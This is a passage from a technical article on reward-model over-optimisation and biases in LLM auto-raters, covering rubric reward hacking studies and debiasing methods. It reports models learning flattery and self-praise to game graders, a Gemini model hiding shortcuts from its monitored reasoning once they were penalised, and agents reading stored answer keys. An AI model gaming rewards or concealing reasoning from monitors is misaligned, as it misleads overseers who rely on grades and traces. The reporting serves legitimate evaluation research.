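When errors are normally distributed, the score increasingly exaggerates the gain, but quality keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normal. The rare flaw makes the errors heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. A search through 1,000 answers finds at least one flawed answer 63% of the time and always selects it, so quality falls even though the score keeps rising. Checking the auto-rater on 200 answers would probably miss the flaw.

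If the auto-rater's error is independent of quality, the answer it selects is still, on average, at least as good as one picked at random. Quality can fall below its starting point only if the auto-rater tends to overrate worse answers. Gao and colleagues describe how this can happen with length. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better at any length. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length makes answers worse but still raises their scores.

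### The scaling study of 2022

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed far more grades than people could provide, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and used the gold model to grade the results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

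best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best choice would be to pick from about 1,400 answers, and any further search would make the result worse. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

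Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot did not over-optimise faster than a smaller one, though the team tried only two sizes. The team also used the gold model to define the right answer and did not check whether people would have agreed with it, so the experiment covers only part of the problem.

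Training directly on preference pairs also leads to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits this method, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and adds the amount of training data to the formula. Performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds ln M, further optimisation gains nothing. More labels raise this limit, but doubling it would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million,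 which would be very expensive.

### Rubric rewards under pressure

Two experiments at the data company Scale AI show that models also exploit graders that use rubrics. A rubric breaks a grade into specific questions, which might leave less room for error than one overall score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met all three panel models judged unmet.

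| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

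Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only 10.3% of the medical criteria. By the end, about two thirds of the new credits it gave the model were undeserved. Some of this would be expected even without hacking, because once a model stops improving, most new credits come from chance changes in its answers and the grader's verdicts. But the weak grader's rewards kept rising sharply while the panel's levelled off, and between steps 200 and 450 the model lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench.

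In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another third, the grader inferred something the answer had not stated. In the rest, the answer matched the topic of a criterion but not its exact claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

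In the other experiment, reported in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on grades from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the model on questions from other datasets. On the hard part of HealthBench, the two graders' scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score later reached 72% while Claude's fell, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

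A gap alone could just mean that one grader is stricter. The team relies instead on the change in direction, because a grader that was always 30 points too generous would not make the held-out grader's score fall. The held-out grader could produce the same pattern if its own errors changed as the answers changed, but the panel in the first experiment had three members from different companies and showed a similar divergence.

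Both experiments give only indirect evidence of how people would judge the trained models' answers. The panel members agreed with human experts on medical and science criteria about as well as experts agree with each other in comparable datasets. But people did not grade the trained models' answers. Thousands of an auto-rater's verdicts had shaped those answers, which may be the kind on which models and people disagree.

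### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the model trained with the strong medical grader to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

On scales of 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from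 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The panel's verdict without the rubric may be somewhat too harsh. In the October 2026 rerun of the CALM tests, language models from 2026 marked down padded answers even when they were the better answers, so the panel may penalize long answers more than patients or doctors would. This could explain some of the drop in conciseness and overall quality, but it doesn't easily explain the increase in incorrect claims that the team also found.

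### What models learn

Models trained to please an auto-rater most consistently learn to write more. In the medical runs, answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, some of them wrong. Yang and colleagues found that late in training, the model's answers all followed much the same template. This is consistent with a rubric that repeats general criteria such as "well-organized" across many questions, because one formatting habit can then earn a reward on all of them. Other teams have reported that models learned to use flattery and to claim that their own answers were correct.

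A real auto-rater has many biases at once, so such reports don't show which bias caused which habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with its normal rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer contained a chosen cue. They tested four cues on each of two datasets, one of medical questions and one of instruction following. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps.

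| Training | HealthBench | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score without a bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for words of blessing | 43.2 | not exploited |
| Bonus for a particular format | not exploited | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Every bonus that the model exploited reduced its improvement, and four of the six left it worse than it was before training. The bonus was unusually large, equal to the rubric score that the study counted as success, so real biases probably take longer to do as much harm.

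The model exploited a cue sooner when the cue already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in failures, and the model did not exploit it until step 478. This makes hacking harder to spot early, because the cues that models pick up fastest are also the easiest to mistake for quality.

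### Why small biases matter more in training

A bias can affect training without changing any verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues found that such a bias can still change the grader's probability. If flattery raises the grader's probability that an answer is good from 0.80 to 0.82, the answer passes either way, but a reward based on that probability rises by 0.02.

GRPO can magnify such a difference. Suppose that eight of 16 equally good replies flatter the user and earn 0.82, while the others earn 0.80. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the flattering replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If flattery were worth 0.20 instead of 0.02, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread within the group. When the replies also differ in quality, the bias has much less influence on any one question, but it doesn't average out because it pushes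 in the same direction on every question. A perturbation test for an auto-rater that will supply rewards should therefore measure how far the score moves as well as count changed verdicts.

### Gaming at a current developer

The experiments above used small models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but developers of the largest models face the same problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in rare cases during training, Google's model tried to game its grading.

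In one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, where a monitor could have seen them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A team that responds to reward hacking by having an auto-rater punish every visible sign of it could end up with a model whose hacking is harder to find.

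### Tuning towards a leaderboard

A team can over-optimise without training on a grader. Suppose it tries 16 equally good versions of a chatbot on an automatically graded leaderboard and reports the highest scorer. If chance moves each score by about two points, the winner will appear about 3.5 points better than it is. If the leaderboard's grader also gives higher scores to a certain style, the team will tend to choose a version with that style.

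Models that have learned to please one auto-rater can also do well with another. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark graded by a language model, while the model trained for instruction following without a bonus scored 8.5. The difference is small and could be chance, but the benchmark scores did not show that the self-praising model was much worse at following instructions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders used for training, describes a model trained against a reasoning grader. Its answers also misled a stronger grader that was kept out of training to check it, and it won 89.6% of its comparisons in Arena-Hard's creative-writing category.

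Automatic prompt tuning carries the same risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote an auto-rater's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The program running the auto-rater could no longer read its output, so it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since most reference scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder text as an improvement. This is one practitioner's report on fairly small test sets, but it shows how a search for better scores can exploit faults in the software around a grader as well as in the grader.

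### Are rubric rewards still worth using?

Rubric rewards improve models on tasks without an answer key. Training against the grader without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. In both Scale AI experiments, scores from held-out graders rose substantially before any decline, and with the strong grader they were still rising when training ended. For medical advice or research summaries, the realistic alternatives are expensive human grades or no reinforcement learning.

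However, the gains are narrower than the headline scores suggest. HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so training on medical rubrics prepares a model for that kind of test. After the same training, Qwen3-4B's score on a general writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. In the comparison without rubrics, even the medical model trained with the strong grader lost to the original. Rubric training clearly teaches a model to cover more of what a good answer should contain, but it is much less certain whether readers prefer the result overall. The most direct test would be a blind comparison by physicians of answers from before and after training.

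### Limiting the damage

Training with a more accurate grader was the most effective remedy in these experiments. With the strong grader, the medical model lost 0.95 points of overall quality instead of 2.26. Strong graders cost substantially more to run on every answer, which is partly why weak ones remain common.

A cheaper option is to train against a weak grader and use a better one to decide when to stop. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, Claude's score peaked at step 240, which would have been a reason to stop there, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score gave no reason to stop. This second grader should come from a different model family than the training grader, though it may still share some of the training grader's mistakes. It also becomes less independent each time a team uses it to choose between versions. In the 2022 study, the standard precaution of penalising the model for moving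 too far from its starting point worked like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't need a second grader. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A team can use it to tell when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric is good.

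Changing the target during training makes it harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly removed some criteria from each rubric at every step, removing the same ones for every answer in a group so that the rewards stayed comparable. With about half of the criteria removed, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on the medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have given higher scores, 31.2% and 67.5%, although picking the highest point of a noisy curve inflates those figures a little. Removing criteria is therefore most useful when a team can't afford a held-out grader or has to train for a long time.

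Another option is to update the grader as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers should help, and that each doubling of the number of retraining rounds should add the same benefit, but they did not test this. With a rubric, the equivalent is to read the model's recent answers and add criteria for whatever has gone wrong, especially penalties for errors and irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this, but it is untested in their setting.

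Splitting a task into easily checked parts seems to help training even when it makes the grader less accurate overall. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a checklist grader scored lower than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of graders, but produced better models when used for training. This may be because concrete yes-or-no questions leave less room to earn points through style. Benchmark accuracy is also an incomplete guide to how well a grader will work in training, because it measures errors on ordinary answers, while training pushes models towards unusual ones. How the rubrics are written matters too. Models trained on rubrics whose writers had a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one.

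Where a program can check part of the work, its result should override the auto-rater's. Wahi's current system rejects any change that fails an automatic check, even if the auto-rater approved it. The system also hides a set of test cases from the parts that propose changes. Wahi adds a few cases that can be passed only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Some earlier agents had scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true pass rate was 68%.

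## Can the grader be designed so that it is less biased?

Training magnifies whatever an auto-rater wrongly rewards, so removing a bias from the grader is better than discovering it in the trained model. Many remedies need no new human grades. They change what the grader sees, what it has to decide, or how a program combines its verdicts. Other remedies adjust the finished grade, retrain the grader, or alter its internal activations. Panels of graders can also help, but only if their members make different mistakes.

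### Why instructions are not enough

The easiest remedy is to tell the grader what to ignore. Lukassen and colleagues put such an instruction in every prompt of their CALM rerun, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias. They ran no prompts without the instruction, so the rerun can't show how much it helped.

Warning a grader about self-preference didn't help either. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied the reference verdicts. Reminding Llama of its tendency to favour itself changed none of the verdicts in which it had wrongly preferred its own summary. An instruction probably works only if the grader can detect when a cue is influencing it.

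### Hiding what should not count

Removing a cue is safer than asking the grader to disregard it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had Llama 3.1 8B score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, then score the same answers with a short note attached. A note saying that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the average score by 1.6 points. Attributing the answer to a disliked group, such as extremists, lowered the average by 0.9, and attributing it to an outdated model, such as GPT-2, lowered the average by 0.4. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average by 0.8. Stronger graders changed their scores less, but even GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.36 points on average across the unfavourable cues.

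Deleting such notes, along with model names and earlier ratings, is easy and leaves the answer intact. But it does not hide the author's style, which is one reason hiding names does little to reduce self-preference.

### Grading in both orders

Position bias is easy to counter because a program can swap the answers. The usual rule, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to grade each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls to the grader.

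If the grader returns probabilities, averaging them across the two orders keeps more information than the tie rule. Suppose a grader gives blog post A a 0.70 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The tie rule discards this pair because the two verdicts disagree, while the average of 0.55 slightly favours A. If the grader adds the same 0.15 to whichever post comes first, averaging removes that bias exactly.

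Order has so little effect on the language models of 2026 that the second call is mainly useful for identifying unstable verdicts. Typed decision models can benefit more from the second call, and it costs almost nothing to run on them.

### Narrower questions and coarser scales

A rubric can reduce bias by leaving the grader less room to rely on a general impression. If the only question is whether a medical reply names the dose, a warm tone should matter less than it would for an overall score. Asking one question per call stops the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but ten criteria then need ten calls. In the 20-model study, having graders choose separately on each quality cut self-preference by almost a third. However, a grader may still lack the knowledge to answer a precise question, and GPT-5 overlooked many failures in its own programs even when it checked them test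 by test.

Coarser scales remove distinctions that the grader can't make reliably. In ELITR-Bench, a study of meeting assistants, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but comparison with human scores showed that the ten grades fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites this result as the reason for using a scale from 0 to 2.

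This seems to conflict with Subramanian's finding that a scale from 1 to 100 broke most of the ties for the top score. But when a finer scale breaks a tie, the answer that wins may not be better. A coarse scale suits a report on whether answers are acceptable, where false precision would mislead. A fine scale makes more sense when a program has to pick one of sixteen answers and a weak hint is better than choosing at random.

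### Worked examples and reference answers

Some prompts include a few example comparisons with the correct verdicts filled in. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, such examples raised the share of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompts made each call about four times as expensive. The team cautioned that a more consistent grader is not necessarily more accurate and that the examples might introduce new biases. For instance, if the better answer is the longer one in every example, the grader may learn to prefer longer answers.

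For questions with one right answer, a reference answer can do more than worked examples, because it supplies knowledge that the grader may lack.

### Controlling for length

No one can show a grader an answer without its length. A team can instead estimate how much length affects the verdicts and remove that effect from the final score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an auto-rater compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The method fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

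P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ × γ)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general advantage over the baseline;
- ΔL, how much longer its answer to this question is than the baseline's, and s, the standard deviation of that difference across questions;
- φ, the effect of length, with tanh limiting the influence of extreme differences;
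- γ, the difficulty of the question, and ψ, how much the model's advantage depends on difficulty.

After fitting the regression, the method sets ΔL to zero, keeps the model's estimated advantage and the set of questions fixed, and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers were always the same length.

Suppose θ is 0.4, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 1.01, which gives a 73% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is 0.4 and the chance is 60%. The correction lowers the estimated chance of winning by 13 percentage points and requires no extra grading calls.

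In 2024, controlling for response length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that the correction removed more undeserved than deserved credit.

The main objection is that the correction removes some of the advantage long answers earn by being better, along with some of the advantage they get from the grader's bias. Suppose a model answers simple questions about a drug briefly, but adds the dose and the side effects when they matter. Its longest answers are then its best and win most often. The regression measures only that long answers win, so it assigns part of their quality to φ and removes it. Even if the correction improves the overall ranking, it may still be unfair to a model like this one. To separate earned from unearned length, the method would need other evidence about which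 answers are better, such as human grades.

### Nine strategies on five graders

Soumik compared nine grading strategies, including many of these remedies, in one trial from April to June 2025. The strategies were a plain prompt, a rubric with five criteria, reasoning before the verdict, grading in both orders, a reference answer, two kinds of ensemble and two combinations. The cheaper combination asked for reasoning and rubric scores together and graded in both orders. The table shows agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons for the five strategies that Soumik reports in most detail.

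| Grader | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The table contains 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, so at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one to look significant even if no strategy worked. In the study's main regression, five gains were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it: the combination for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning for Claude. Under a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combination remained significant.

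Flash with the combination reached the highest agreement of any configuration, 71.0%, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude with the same strategy reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the trial shows that the cheaper grader can match the more expensive one, but not that it is better. The trial was too small to detect gains of less than four or five points.

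The strategies performed very differently on 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

| Grader | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
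| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but most of the graders called only 3% or 4% ties with the plain prompt. Turning conflicting verdicts into ties can therefore raise agreement with people. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the same rule discards correct verdicts. For a team that expects a clear winner in every pair, averaging the results from the two orders or asking the grader again is better than declaring a tie.

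Declaring more ties is not enough to improve a grader. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% with almost no gain. Claude improved even though the combination cut its share of ties from 24% to 12%. Its verdicts conflicted less often after it reasoned through a rubric, so the tie rule applied to fewer pairs.

The rubric alone had little effect on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by eight points. The graders scored all five criteria in one call, then chose a winner that did not have to match their scores, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of asking one question at a time.

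Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. On a scale where 0 is neutral, reasoning reduced the preference for formatted answers from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude. But the combination that improved Flash's agreement also increased its preference for longer answers from +0.24 to +0.36, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28. No strategy reduced length bias in every grader. A team should therefore repeat its perturbation tests after changing the prompt, even when agreement with people has gone up.

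Soumik recommends converting answers to a common format before grading. This matters most for technical work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred the formatted answer on every maths question, but had little or no such preference in creative writing. This conversion is inappropriate, however, when the grade should reflect how easy an answer is to use.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

All of these remedies target biases that somebody has already noticed. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and repeats a cycle up to four times:

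1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The grader compares the answers and explains its verdicts. When it picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each proposed bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, the benchmark of right and wrong answers. If the grader's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next cycle.

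The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and these biases raised the JudgeBench error rate by 6.9 points on average. One was novelty bias, a preference for unusual information. Another was exact-match bias, a preference for answers that repeat the wording of a source or reference over equally correct answers that don't. Exact-match bias is a particular risk in reference-guided grading.

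The number of biases is probably too high, because any rise in the error rate counts and a proposed bias with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. Length may also explain much of the increase in errors. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% after the team cut them to the length of the original answers. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as evidence that the biases matter apart from length. But cutting the answers may also have removed some of the biased text, so we can't tell from this test how much of the increase came from length and how much from the biases.

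The team used biases from the smallest model to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They kept only rewritten items that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly with the two answers in both orders, then had people remove items whose answers had become equivalent. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178 items, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong on 20.4%. This selection makes the error rates much higher than they would be on a normal set of answers. Still, weaknesses found with little compute in a tiny model clearly carried over to a much larger one.

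### Multicalibration

A team can look for any group of comparisons in which the grader's confidence is systematically wrong, instead of naming each bias. A grader is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the cases where it gives that answer a probability of 0.70, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires the grader to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, such as pairs whose first answer is longer or comes from the grader's own model family.

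Let p be the grader's probability that the first answer is better, and let y be 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they don't. For every group g and every band of confidence I, multicalibration requires

|average of (y − p) in group g when p is in I| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The formal definition adjusts the tolerance for the size and variability of each group.

A grader can be calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose it gives the first answer a probability of 0.70 in 100 comparisons:

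| First answer is | Comparisons | People prefer it | Grader's probability | Adjustment | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 50 | 28 (56%) | 0.70 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Shorter | 50 | 42 (84%) | 0.70 | +0.14 | 0.84 |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |

The grader looks perfect on the bottom row, but it overrates longer answers and underrates shorter ones by 14 points. The adjustment corrects both.

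The procedure then checks other groups. Suppose the first answer comes from the grader's own model family in 40 of the comparisons, 20 from each row. The grader's average probability for the first answer in these comparisons is now 0.70, but people prefer that answer in only 60% of them, so the procedure subtracts 0.10 from each probability. This lowers the averages for longer and shorter answers by 0.04, so the procedure has to raise both slightly. It repeats these corrections until no group's error exceeds the tolerance. Any answer whose probability crosses 0.5 changes from winner to loser, or the reverse.

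*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea without a list of groups. Its method, CaLLM, represents the difference between the two answers as a list of numbers that captures aspects of meaning and style. An existing multicalibration algorithm then uses those numbers and the grader's original probability to find patterns in the grader's errors. The paper's proof shows that this can limit even a bias that no one has named, provided that the numbers capture its pattern of errors.

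The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and five datasets of human preferences or labels. The table gives the median reduction in the largest group error compared with the best of four other methods, including length control.

| Bias | CaLLM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. When the researchers also told the algorithm which pairs differed in order, length or family, errors fell further on every dataset, by about a third on average for length. So it is still worth telling the algorithm about the biases a team knows of.

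CaLLM partly addresses the objection to length control. It compares the grader with people, so it removes only the part of the grader's preference for length that people don't share. It therefore can't remove any bias that the grader and people have in common.

CaLLM also needs far more human labels than the simpler remedies. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of each dataset, or about 570 comparisons in the smallest and 59,000 in the largest. On the smallest, MT-Bench, the largest group errors for position and family were still around 12 to 13 points. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, which provide little data for measuring an error. CaLLM corrects individual verdicts, but a team that needs only an accurate overall score can correct that score statistically with fewer labels.

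### Training on debiased pairs

Developers can also train a grader to resist misleading cues. They take two answers, add a cue such as a confident tone to the worse one, and train the grader to keep choosing the better one. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, use reinforcement learning to do this for graders that write out their verdicts. For reward models, they use contrastive learning, which widens the gap between the two answers' scores. They report that both methods reduced bias while largely preserving accuracy on ordinary answers.

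Lai and colleagues tested this with the biases their system had found, and measured the error rate on RewardBench:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| The same pairs with biases added to the worse answers | 13.3% | 20.3% |

The added biases made the training data much better, but the graders improved by only about a point. Mistral's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% on reasoning but rose from 13.6% to 20.2% on safety, so the training would have made it worse for a team using it to screen harmful answers.

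*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages, first on graded examples with rubrics, then on pairs of biased and unbiased verdicts, and finally with rewards for single-answer scores that matched its pairwise choices. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out the debiasing stage reduced performance by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three tests, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. Agreement between the model's single-answer scores and its pairwise choices rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still contradicted each other in about a third of cases.

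Training a grader takes more resources at the start than writing a new prompt, but each grade can then take little compute. The FairJudge model graded 1,000 items in 79 seconds on one consumer graphics card when it gave only its verdict.

### Shifting a grader's internal activations

Steering changes a grader's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. A language model processes text as lists of numbers, called activations, that pass from layer to layer. Researchers record the activations when the grader judges fairly and when it judges with a bias, then subtract the biased average from the fair average to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations during grading should push the grader towards fairer verdicts.

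Barzdukas and colleagues tried this on Llama's preference for its own summaries. They built vectors by averaging, as above, and by optimisation, which searches for the vector that best produces the desired verdicts. The figures are for prompts that hid who wrote each summary, except for fine-tuning and the reminder, for which they report a single result.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
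|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

An ideal method would score 100% in the first column and zero in the others. The reminder's row is strange, because it is hard to see how a prompt could reverse every justified vote without reversing any unjustified ones, so the only reliable finding from that row is that the reminder didn't help.

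Steering corrected nearly all of the biased votes but overturned many sound ones. In the earlier example, a grader compared its own answers to 100 questions with a rival's. It rightly chose its own answer 57 times, wrongly chose it 16 times and rightly chose the rival's 24 times. At the rates in the table, the optimised vector would correct about 16 mistakes and create about 39. Fine-tuning would correct about 8 and create about 8. These results come from one small model and one task, but a 97% correction rate is clearly little evidence that a method improves the grades.

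Xu and colleagues found similar directions for other biases in three open models. Shifting the activations one way lowered scores on clean answers, as a misleading cue would, and shifting them the other way brought scores on biased answers back close to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the direction matters. Each bias had its own direction, and using the direction for a different bias worked less than half as well. They present this as evidence about how bias arises inside a grader, not as a way to remove it.

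The directions may be more useful as a warning signal. A simple predictor based on them estimated which answers would lose at least one point because of a misleading cue. On three benchmarks held out from its training, it ranked an affected answer as riskier than an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A team could send only the riskiest grades to a person. The method requires access to the grader's activations, so it works only with open models or with the developer's help. The team also has to find the directions again for each new grader.

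## How can a few human grades correct many automatic ones?

A team that needs only an accurate overall score can leave the auto-rater's biases in place and correct the score afterwards. People grade a small sample of answers, called the calibration set, and the auto-rater grades both that sample and a much larger one. The differences between the human and automatic grades on the calibration set show how far to adjust the auto-rater's overall score on the larger sample.

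Suppose an auto-rater passes 60% of 2,000 answers. Another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, have both human and automatic grades:

| | Auto-rater passes | Auto-rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People say incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |

With the human grades as ground truth, the estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and the estimated specificity is 0.7.

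### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a is the expected automatic score and x is the true score, the earlier formula for the expected score simplifies to

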